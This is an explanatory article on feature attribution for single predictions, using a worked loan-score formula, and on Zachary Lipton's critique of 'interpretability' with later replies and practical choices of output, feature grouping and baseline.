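# Feature attribution: scoring the inputs behind a single prediction, and Lipton's critique of interpretability

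## What a feature attribution says about one prediction

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that describe how much each input of a predictive model contributed to a single prediction. Suppose a model predicts flu from a patient's record. An attribution for that patient might give positive scores to sneezing and headache, and a negative score to the absence of fatigue, which counted against the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this example to argue that a doctor who sees such a list can judge the prediction better than one who sees only the word "flu".

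A model here is any rule that turns inputs into an output, usually one that a computer has fitted to past examples. The inputs are called features, such as a patient's age, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review. The output for a particular case is the prediction, such as a probability, a price or a risk score.

Attributions of this kind are local, which means they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, and the two can conflict. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. Across their test set of 4,512 compounds, a structure called an epoxide generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but in almost every steroid that contained one, its effect was slightly negative. Chemists already knew that epoxides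 do not make steroids mutagenic, so the model had learned a real exception, which a global ranking of features would have hidden.

Attributions are also post-hoc, meaning they are computed for a finished model and don't change how it predicts. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar contrasts post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable by design, such as a decision tree short enough for a person to read. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton also distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, which means some understanding of a model's mechanism.

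### A loan application

A model small enough to work by hand makes the difficulties visible. Imagine a lender that scores applicants with the formula

f = d·m² − y

where d is debt in tens of thousands, m is the number of missed payments and y is years in the present job. A higher score means a riskier applicant. No real lender would use this formula, but it shares one awkward property with real models: two of its features multiply each other, so neither has an effect of its own that one could read off separately.

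One applicant owes 30,000, has missed two payments and has been in their current job for two years. The input is (3, 2, 2) and the score is 3·2² − 2 = 10. Which feature mattered most to this score?

The obvious way to find out is to remove each feature and see how the score changes. But the formula needs a number for every feature, so removing one means replacing its value, most simply with zero. The baseline, the input we compare the applicant with, is then (0, 0, 0). It scores 0, which leaves 10 points to explain.

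- With debt at zero, the score is 0·2² − 2 = −2. It has dropped by 12.
- With missed payments at zero, the score is 3·0² − 2 = −2. It has again dropped by 12.
- With years in the job at zero, the score is 3·2² − 0 = 12. It has risen by 2, so the drop is −2.

The attribution is (12, 12, −2). These scores add up to 22, although there were only 10 points to explain. The term d·m² contributes 12 points and becomes zero if either debt or missed payments is zero, so both features get credit for the same 12 points. Many attribution methods satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores always add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline, but removing one feature at a time does not.

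Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give the general form of the calculation. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S count as known, and N for the set of all features. The score of feature i is then

v(N) − v(N without i).

This formula only compares the complete input with versions that lack one feature. It doesn't measure the effect of removing debt when missed payments have already been removed, which is why Covert and colleagues point out that the method neglects interactions between features.

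Hiding one input at a time can also produce scores that are too small. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is true. Hiding either 1 leaves the answer true, so both inputs get a score of zero. Similarly, if a lender refuses anyone with high debt *or* a bad payment record, each factor would score zero for an applicant who has both.

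People remove features one at a time mostly because it takes little computation. It needs one extra run of the model per feature, whereas a method that examines every combination of 30 features needs about a billion runs. It is also easy to understand, especially with pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how an image classifier's output changed at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the classifier's top answer was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the top answer became "tennis ball". They took this as evidence that the network was locating the object and not just using the background, which was an open question about image classifiers at the time.

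### "Mattered" in what sense?

By one-at-a-time removal, debt and missed payments tie for first place. Other definitions of "mattered" sound just as reasonable and give other winners.

One could instead start from the baseline and add each feature alone. Debt without missed payments contributes nothing, and neither do missed payments without debt, so only years in the job gets a nonzero score. One could also keep the removal method but change the baseline, for instance to a typical approved applicant, (1, 1, 2), who scores −1. Missed payments then score slightly higher than debt, and years in the job scores zero because the two applicants have the same value for it.

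One could also ask about the effect of small changes. The gradient of a model is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For this applicant, the slope is m² = 4 for debt, 2dm = 12 for missed payments and −1 for years in the job.

| Meaning of "mattered" | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job |
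|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the feature goes to zero | 12 | 12 | −2 |
| Rise when the feature joins the zero baseline alone | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Drop when the feature takes the typical approved applicant's value | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Slope at the applicant's own values | 4 | 12 | −1 |

Debt can also rank first outright, because the slopes depend on the units. If the lender recorded debt in hundreds of thousands instead of tens of thousands, its slope would be 40 instead of 4, but the model would make the same predictions for the same people. So any of the three features can rank first under a suitable definition.

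Each of these rows is a correct answer to a different question about the same formula, so we cannot say which feature mattered most until we choose one of those questions. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach the same conclusion about the methods used in practice. Every method depends on assumptions, including assumptions about the baseline, and its scores mean little to a reader who does not know them.

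### Causes, counterfactuals and weights

An attribution describes how the model made its prediction, though people often read it as an account of why something happens in the world. Baehrens and colleagues note that their own method explains the model, which may or may not capture the true situation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model trained on such data may rely on the ID number, and a good attribution will then give it a large score, which is valuable to whoever built the model but doesn't explain the patients' illness.

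In the loan example, a score of 12 for debt does not show that debt makes people default, since illness might lead to both. It also does not show how the applicant's risk score would change if the applicant paid off some of the debt. Halving the debt in the formula lowers the score from 10 to 4. But a person with half the debt might also miss fewer payments, and with one missed payment instead of two the score would be −0.5. The removal calculation left out this possible change because it held missed payments fixed. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions and can rely on them even less often.

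A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the prediction to come out differently. Suppose the lender accepts any score up to 1. This applicant would then have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, or with a debt of 7,500 instead of 30,000, or after eleven years in the job instead of two. The attribution (12, 12, −2) doesn't include this information. The score for years in the job is small, and it is negative because those years already helped the applicant, but enough additional years would still have got them the loan. Molnar considers counterfactuals well suited to justifying a single decision because they use the model's actual outputs. He is more doubtful about attributions, which are estimates rather than model outputs.

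A feature's score can vary from person to person even though its weight, the number by which a linear model multiplies the feature before adding up the results, is the same for everybody. In the loan formula, years in the job always has a weight of −1. Compared with the typical approved applicant, who has two years in the job, this applicant scores 0 for that feature because they also have two years, while someone with twelve years would score −10. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the score for a linear model with independent features as the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value.

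Weights are also easy to misread. In an example from an older chapter by Molnar, *Scope of Interpretability*, a model of flat prices gives the number of rooms a negative weight. This is because the model already includes the size of the flat, and at a given size more rooms means smaller rooms. The weight doesn't show that extra rooms put buyers off in general.

### How the methods developed

Researchers were explaining single predictions before today's neural networks existed. In the early 1990s, those working on expert systems measured how much a conclusion weakened when they left out a piece of evidence. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues instead used the gradient of the predicted probability as the explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) then applied gradients to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's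 weight shows its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A single backward pass through the network gives a slope for every pixel, and a picture of these slopes is called a saliency map. The maps contained enough information about position that Simonyan and colleagues could use them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, even though their network had never seen a label for an object's position. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

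A second line of work used only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the original model near that input. The simple model's weights become the explanation. Meanwhile, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It takes every possible combination of players into account, which fixes the "1 OR 1" failure. Lundberg and Lee combined these approaches in 2017. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one effect per feature, proved that only Shapley values meet a certain set of conditions on such sums, and named their version SHAP. Three years later, Covert and colleagues described 26 methods as variations on removing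 features.

Medical researchers now routinely use SHAP. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a large German university hospital to predict which inpatients would fall. At the threshold they chose, the model flagged 9,139 patients in the test data, including 1,450 of the 2,164 who fell. They then computed SHAP scores for individual patients and used the scores to sort the patients into nine groups. Two of the groups had about the same predicted risk and about the same rate of actual falls, so predicted risk alone would not have distinguished them, but SHAP attributed the risk mainly to rehabilitation problems in one group and to complex treatment, radiotherapy and chemotherapy in the other.

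A reader of the study could also easily mistake attribution for cause. Computed tomography scans were among the features that raised predicted risk most in several groups, but cancelling scans would not prevent falls. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues warn that several of the main predictors, such as age and earlier falls, cannot be changed, and that their matching of preventive measures to profiles is meant to prompt staff and has not been tested as a treatment. They want further validation before any ward uses the system.

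In a study of falls among 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP scores from a complex model to decide which features to drop from a much simpler one, and where to add curves and interactions. When the simpler model started with 59 features, these changes raised its C-index, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, only from 0.715 to 0.719. When it started with all 409 available features, they raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722 and cut the number of parameters from 423 to 129.

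## What Lipton found unclear in the word "interpretability"

We couldn't say which feature mattered most to the loan score until we fixed a meaning for "mattered". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) made a similar complaint about "interpretability". He observed that researchers kept presenting their models as interpretable without saying what they meant. In the literature, he found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons and used the word for different properties, so the claim that a model "is interpretable" sounded more scientific than it was.

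Lipton first made the argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post he wrote for the website KDnuggets as a PhD student. In it he challenged the popular belief that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He turned the post into a workshop paper in 2016, revised that early in 2017, and published a rewritten version in 2018 in two computing magazines, *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*. In the 2018 version, he criticizes explanation methods more strongly and writes less about the rights of the people whom models are used to judge.

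### When test accuracy leaves something out

Developers usually judge a predictive model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes on data held back from training. Lipton reasons that anyone who sees a good result on this test and still asks for an interpretation must want something the test doesn't measure. In his hiring example, a company wants productive staff, but it also wants its choices to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximise. People ask for interpretability as a proxy for goals like these.

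We can't tell whether an explanation is good until we know which goal it is supposed to serve. Lipton found five such goals in the literature.

Many papers promise that interpretability will lead to trust. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without an interpretation. Trust might also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding is useful. Or it might mean confidence that the model serves the real goal. A police force could trust a model to forecast recorded crime accurately but not to correct for racial bias in the records, or for the effect of its own forecasts on where officers make arrests. Lipton also considers trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control loses nothing if the model fails only where people fail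 too, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, there is a reason to keep a human supervisor.

Other researchers hope to learn about causes. A simple statistical model can show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. But a model trained to predict learns only associations, and an unobserved third factor may cause both of the things it associates. Lipton thinks interpretation can at most suggest causal hypotheses, which scientists then have to test.

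Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton takes an example from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. Past patients with asthma had in fact died less often, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients might lose the care that had kept them alive, and the prediction would become false.

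Test accuracy would not expose this problem. The patients with asthma in the test set had received the same extra care, so the rule would improve the test result. A feature attribution might expose it, because a doctor could notice that asthma had a negative score and ask why. The doctor could not tell from the score alone whether the asthma or the treatment had lowered the risk.

People can also change the conditions on purpose. The credit-scoring company FICO uses a simple statistical model and gives interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in the model by asking for higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same. In the workshop paper, Lipton wrote that such tactics do not change a person's underlying ability to repay. In the 2018 versions, he wrote that they may change it, which weakens the example, since a tactic that makes someone better able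 to repay doesn't mislead the lender.

The fourth aim, informativeness, applies when a person makes the decision and the model only advises. The workshop paper compares this to a PhD student who asks a supervisor where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone would help little, because the student can't combine it with what they already know. A diagnostic model could be more useful to a doctor if it also showed similar past cases, even if they revealed nothing about how the model works.

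Finally, people want fair and ethical decisions. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and accuracy figures offer little assurance that such predictions don't discriminate by race. Lipton developed this aim further in the workshop paper than in its successor. The European Union's new data protection rules suggested that people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision. Lipton argued that this would require explanations that give clear reasoning from falsifiable claims, and some way to dispute those claims and get the decision changed. He added that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

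The 2018 versions dropped this passage. Their new introduction mentions that a refused loan applicant may want to challenge a flawed premise, but it sets no standard for the explanation. That is a pity, because the two requirements were among the most usable parts of the paper. The statement "our records show two missed payments" meets the first requirement, since the records may be wrong. A score of 12 for missed payments gives the applicant nothing to check unless the record behind it is included.

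### Transparency at three levels

Lipton sorts the proposed ways to make models interpretable into two groups. The first, transparency, concerns how the model works. He considers it for the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula passes easily. A linear model with enough features fails, and so does a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that people could disagree only by a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model can take little effort to work through, since a decision tree may be enormous although each prediction follows a single short path through it.

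*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Anonymous or heavily transformed features rule this out. Even the weights of plain features need careful interpretation. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Presumably this is because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination indicates vulnerability if the model has no better sign of it.

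*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee in advance. The notion doesn't apply to the loan formula, because it wasn't produced by training. He also pointed out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Four kinds of explanation after the fact

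The second group of remedies consists of post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton distinguishes four kinds.

- A text explanation gives reasons in words. In one system he describes, one model chose actions and another learned to produce the sort of explanation that human players had given for theirs.
- A visualization gives a picture of what a model has learned. Researchers at Google altered images so as to excite chosen parts of a network more strongly, and dog faces appeared, probably because the network had trained on so many animal photographs.
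- A local explanation describes what the model depends on near one input. Feature attributions belong here.
- An explanation by example presents the cases that the model treats as most similar, such as earlier tumours that resemble the one it has just classified as malignant.

These kinds overlap because two are defined by their format and the other two by their content. For example, a saliency map, the picture of a network's slopes from the previous section, is both a visualization and a local explanation.

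All four are attractive because they leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its predictive performance. They are also the only kind of interpretability that people have. Humans explain their decisions, but for all we know, the process that produces the explanation is separate from the one that produced the decision.

In the system with two models, the second model imitated human explanations, so its explanations could sound plausible without describing the first model's choices. In 2018 Lipton added that the literature on text explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people which explanation they preferred. He made a similar remark about visualizations.

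Language models have made text explanations far more common, because the same system can now give an answer and the reasons for it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked a group of researchers whether such a model still needs to be interpretable. Kyunghyun Cho replied that a model's account of itself has nothing to do with interpretability, since nothing guarantees that the account is strongly tied to the mechanism. Melanie Mitchell answered similarly. Lipton had raised this worry about explanations from a separate model, and it applies with little change to models that explain themselves.

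### His remarks on saliency maps and LIME

Lipton objects that each saliency map holds only for its own image. He writes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model are the same for every input.

The loan formula behaves this way. The applicant's slopes were 4 for debt and 12 for missed payments. With one missed payment instead of two, they are 1 and 6, so the slope for debt falls to a quarter of its earlier value even though the debt is the same. Both lists of slopes are correct, but a reader would be wrong to take the first as a general account of the lender's policy. Lipton doesn't measure how often a tiny change to a real image alters its map, so his remark is best read as a warning about what a gradient can guarantee.

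Lipton's criticism of LIME appears only in 2018. LIME has an advantage over saliency maps because it also works on models that have no gradient. But Lipton observes that people mostly use it on models that do have one, where it is unclear what they get beyond a noisy estimate of that gradient. For images, LIME scores patches of neighbouring pixels, so the result may depend heavily on how the user draws the patches. Without a defined objective, nobody can determine which settings are correct.

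The point about the gradient overlooks that LIME often switches features off completely instead of testing a tiny change. In the loan example, setting debt to zero has the same effect as setting missed payments to zero, although their slopes differ. But switching features off strengthens the complaint about settings, because it leaves open what to compare the feature with, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. A word can be left out of a document, but if a loan application requires a salary, the user has to substitute a different one, and it isn't clear which.

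The workshop paper predates SHAP and integrated gradients, a 2017 method that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. The 2018 versions discuss neither. They also omit the Shapley-value scores that Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2010. This is a real gap, because methods of this family start from stated conditions such as completeness and so have a defined objective. But that objective is mathematical. A doctor could not tell from scores that add up to the prediction whether the asthma rule would still hold if treatment changed, and Lipton would presumably have asked which of the five aims completeness serves.

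### How well the conclusions hold

Lipton draws four conclusions. The most famous is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. The three kinds of transparency give roughly this picture:

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten plain features | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Linear, a million plain features | No | Mostly | Yes |
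| Linear, ten heavily engineered features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep network on raw data | No | Inputs only | No |

A linear model can lose one kind of transparency or another, and a compact neural network may well be easier to work through than a linear model with a million features. In genomics, according to the KDnuggets post, the evidence may be spread over so many features that naming the top few would misrepresent the prediction. Lipton also cites his own work on clinical records, in which linear models came close to matching a neural network only with elaborate hand-made features. Neural networks also learn internal representations that suit some post-hoc methods, such as finding similar cases.

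This supports the word "strictly", but not the broader conclusions people sometimes draw from it. Lipton says that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. But his definition of decomposability requires intuitive inputs, parameters and calculations, and a deep network has only intuitive inputs. The post acknowledged that inspecting a network's individual parameters yields no simple explanation. A lender with ten plain features should still expect a linear model to be easier to read than a deep network.

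Lipton also concludes that every claim about interpretability must fix a definition. Researchers can then show directly that a model is transparent in that sense, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. I find this the hardest of the four conclusions to dispute, and Lipton applied it to both sides of the debate a year later. Some critics had dismissed the whole subject because humans aren't interpretable either. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) replied that nobody lives by this principle, since everyone asks other people to explain themselves. People can explain how their actions fit into the world, even though nobody can inspect the mechanism behind them. A small linear model is nearly the reverse, because its mechanism is simple but it comes with no explanation of what in the world it depends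 on. We can't say whether either is "interpretable" without first specifying the sense we mean.

His third conclusion is that transparency can conflict with the wider aims of AI. Developers might win doctors' trust with a simple model and so hold back a more accurate one that would save more patients. This is possible, but Lipton gives no case where it happened, and it depends on the field. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, write that where outcomes involve a lot of chance, one can generally find models that are both readable and highly predictive, while in computer vision the networks that are hard to interpret perform far better. The benefit to patients also depends on more than test accuracy. A slightly less accurate model might do more good if doctors can tell when to overrule it, as they would need to with a model like the pneumonia one.

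In his last conclusion, Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. Developers who tune explanations to please people may produce false ones, whether they mean to or not. Lipton compares this with university admissions, where journalists and social scientists had reported that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Later evidence supports Lipton's critique. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe a 2018 experiment, which Kim co-authored, where many saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. They think researchers had missed this partly because the maps showed what people expected to see. They also mention that some of these methods help people complete a task better or faster, so the same family of methods can produce both misleading and useful explanations.

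### Replies and rival accounts

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim published *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They traced the demand for interpretability to goals that the formal problem leaves out, as Lipton did, but unlike him they offered a single working definition, the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They concentrated on how to test for it. The most demanding tests use real people on the real task, less demanding ones use people on a simplified task, and the least demanding use a formal measure and no people. These tests add something missing from Lipton's paper, since he asks for evidence without saying what would count. But the definition doesn't settle his main question, because a person may understand an explanation perfectly and still find that it doesn't help with what they wanted.

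Maya Krishnan thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. In *Against Interpretability* (2020) she argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that they should discuss those ends instead. If a lender can show in another way that its model doesn't discriminate, it may not need an interpretation. Lipton's five aims are also ends of this kind, but he still wants researchers to say which sense of the word they mean, while Krishnan would often stop using it.

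Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2021 article supports her position on practical grounds, because several of the checks it lists require no understanding of the model. An auditor can compare a lender's decisions across groups and find small disparities that add up over thousands of loans. The developer can also build in a guarantee, such as that a higher income always improves the score. The loan formula has such a guarantee, since more years in the job always lower the risk. But somebody must decide in advance what to check. An auditor who monitored only race and age would not have found the asthma rule. Looking inside the model, or at explanations of its predictions, can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, which seems to me the best reason not to give up on interpretability altogether.

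The philosopher Thomas Grote takes a similar approach to medicine. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, he argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working outside its training setting or may worsen the decisions clinicians make with it.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply that Krishnan's point is compelling but no reason to stop defining the term. They separate three words that the literature tends to mix up. In their view, neural networks are already *explainable* by the same standards that philosophers apply to the rest of science. One traditional standard treats an explanation as a valid deduction from a law and some facts. For a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, we could deduce a grade from a list of every weight and connection and the numbers that encode the image. This deduction is an explanation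 despite its complexity, but hardly anyone could follow it, so it lacks *understandability*, which depends on the reader. *Interpretation* means turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand.

LIME and SHAP replace an unmanageable account of the whole model with a local, approximate one. A critic should examine how the two accounts are related. However, an applicant who was refused a loan gains nothing from learning that the lender's network was explainable all along. Understanding also varies from person to person, so we still have to ask, as Lipton did, who the interpretation is for.

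Mittelstadt and colleagues accept Lipton's categories but doubt that most of the methods in them produce explanations in the everyday sense. They compare local approximations to scientific models such as Newton's physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows those limits can use the model safely, but a layperson who is given an approximation without its limits may come away with false confidence. Lists of separate scores have a further problem. In their example, someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will not change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, may switch to a fly at two, and will accept a spider only if it has eight legs *and* no wings. Fixed, separate scores for legs and wings cannot capture this, for much the same reason that debt and missed payments could not share their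 12 points without some further rule.

Everyday explanations, by contrast, are part of a conversation in which people say why one thing happened instead of another and pick out one or two causes. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore favour counterfactual explanations, which a computer can check exactly. They admit that such an explanation is useless if it concerns a change the person doesn't care about, and that someone with an interest in the outcome can choose explanations that discourage complaints. They also ask for explanations that let people contest a decision, a subject Lipton had dropped.

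### Whether researchers took the advice

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reported that by 2020 researchers had found technical faults in several popular methods and had fixed many of them or developed alternatives. The paper still called for better scientific practice, because fixing individual methods did not address the habits that had allowed the faults.

Lipton himself was more pessimistic in an interview in the 2023 collection by Goldblum and colleagues. He said researchers still promised trust, fairness or causal insight, then delivered importance scores with only a cryptic explanation of what "importance" meant. According to him, research on whether such scores help people in realistic settings had produced "overwhelmingly negative results", yet companies kept marketing the methods, often to placate customers who were uneasy about a model. He also suspected that sceptics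 avoid reviewing interpretability papers, leaving enthusiasts to approve one another's work. He named no particular studies in the interview, and he was not a neutral judge of whether people had listened to him.

More recent work is mixed. Sarpong and Commey were still complaining about unstated causal assumptions in 2026. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) name their intended readers in the title of *T-FIX*, which describes text explanations with features interpretable to experts. Their team includes surgeons, heart specialists and physicists as well as computer scientists. That is close to what Lipton asked for in 2017, when he complained that researchers constantly invoked doctors but seldom asked them what they wanted. His other worry remains, because an explanation can use all the concepts an expert would use and still misdescribe the model. The German study of hospital falls also followed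 part of his advice by stating what its risk profiles were for and what remained untested.

Lipton's advice suggests a working rule that anyone producing an explanation should first name its reader, the question that reader wants answered, and the evidence that would show that the explanation answers it. Suppose the reader is the refused loan applicant, who wants to know whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The evidence is a second run of the formula with that one change, which gives a score of 1 and an acceptance. If the reader is instead a manager who wants to know whether the formula predicts defaults, the evidence has to come from borrowers who did and did not repay. The attribution (12, 12, −2) doesn't answer either question.

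## Choosing the output, the features and the baseline

Once we know who wants an explanation and what they want to know, we have to turn their question into a calculation. With any method, we must decide which number to explain, what counts as one feature, what to compare the case with, and how to remove a feature. Software usually has a default for each, so people often make these decisions without noticing.

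### Which output to explain

Most classifiers first compute a raw score, which can be any number, and then convert it into a probability. With two classes, the usual conversion is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the raw score. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and 10 becomes 99.995%. The curve is steep near 0 and almost flat far from it, so the same change in raw score can change the probability a lot near 0 and very little at the ends.

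Suppose the lender converts its risk score into a probability of default this way. Setting the applicant's years in the job to zero raises the raw score from 10 to 12 but the probability by only 0.004 percentage points. Setting debt to zero lowers the probability by 88 percentage points. For another applicant with a raw score of 0 and the same two years in the job, setting those years to zero would raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

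The ranking of the features can reverse when the output being explained is a probability instead of a raw score. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page of the SHAP documentation, uses a made-up model that adds 1 to the raw score if feature A is positive and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. About half of the comparison cases have a positive A, and only 6% have a B above 1.5. For a case where both features are zero, A scores −0.5 and B scores −6 on the raw scale. On the probability scale, A scores −0.11 and B only −0.03, because even 100 extra points can't raise a probability above 1.

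The documentation recommends raw scores to people who want to add up evidence, and probabilities to those who care about percentage points. Moving from 98% to 99.99% adds 5.3 points to the raw score, while moving from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the two scales rank the important features differently, and describes probabilities as useful for communicating scientific findings.

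*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, favors the raw score over the probability as the output to explain. In its example, the raw score is the sum of two features, each with a baseline of zero. If the features are 50 and 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first feature gets the whole rise, a score of 0.5. If both are 100, they split the same rise and get 0.25 each, so the first feature's score halves even though its contribution to the raw score doubles.

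Raw scores have their own weakness when there are many classes. The model gives each class a raw score, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes no probability, even if the amount varies with the input. As *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out, two networks can make identical predictions around an image and still have very different saliency maps if the maps use raw scores. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) deals with this by subtracting each input's average effect over all classes, so an input that helps every class equally scores zero.

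Explaining the difference between two classes' scores also cancels any contribution they share. If fur in a photograph adds 5 to the raw scores of both "husky" and "wolf", while a collar adds 1 to "husky" alone, fur is the main reason for the "husky" score. But fur contributes nothing to the difference between the scores, and the collar contributes 1. The difference is the right output for explaining why the model didn't choose "wolf", but not for explaining why it detected an animal at all.

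The same choice arises each time a language model produces a token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their effect on the raw score of one output token, and again by their effect on the logarithm of its probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

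If we know the true outcome, we can also explain the model's error instead of its prediction. Each feature's score then shows whether it made the prediction more accurate or less accurate, as Covert and colleagues describe. If our applicant had got a loan elsewhere and repaid it, the scores would show that debt and missed payments made the prediction less accurate.

### What counts as one feature

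Removing one feature at a time gave debt and missed payments 12 points each. If we treat the two as a single feature, the credit record, removing it sets both to zero and lowers the score from 10 to −2. The credit record therefore gets 12 points, rather than the 24 that debt and missed payments got in total. Years in the job still gets −2, so the points now add up to the 10 we wanted to explain.

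Grouping can also make a feature more prominent. Two strongly correlated columns, such as income and tax paid, may share the credit for one underlying fact. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) notes that such columns may each be left off a list of the ten most important features although the group belongs on it. The paper suggests clustering correlated features, but warns that explanations would be hard to compare if the clusters differed from person to person.

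A group's score isn't always the sum of its features' separate scores. *groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as one player when it calculates Shapley values, and proves that the result equals the sum only under certain conditions. For example, suppose a formula multiplies three features whose product is 12, and the baseline sets each feature to zero. The Shapley value divides the 12 equally, so each feature gets 4 and any two get 8 between them. If we merge those two into one group, the 12 is split equally between the group and the third feature, so the group gets 6.

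Categories often need grouping because many models turn a feature such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible occupation. In the census data used in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), this turned 12 features into 106 columns, and occupation alone would have received 15 scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-smoker with a low predicted risk of lung cancer. An explanation may credit the low risk both to "smoker: no" being true and to "smoker: yes" being false. For race, the paper therefore adds up the scores of all the race columns.

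Rounding or grouping a feature's values can change its score. Hwang and colleagues explained a model's income prediction for one person twice, first using exact ages and then replacing each age with the median of one of 12 age ranges. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. They also found that merging certain race categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. They warn that a lender could use such ordinary data processing to hide its reliance on age or race.

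Patel's results are less dramatic. He grouped age in six ways for 120 people and compared the resulting changes in SHAP scores with their chance variation between runs. The score for age changed by more than chance under all six groupings. Depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in this score while their predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of the features barely changed.

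Patel also shows that grouping ages into ranges changes the model's input. With three ranges of equal width, the model receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. The new SHAP scores correctly describe a prediction for a 29-year-old, but it is a mistake to present them as an explanation for a 20-year-old.

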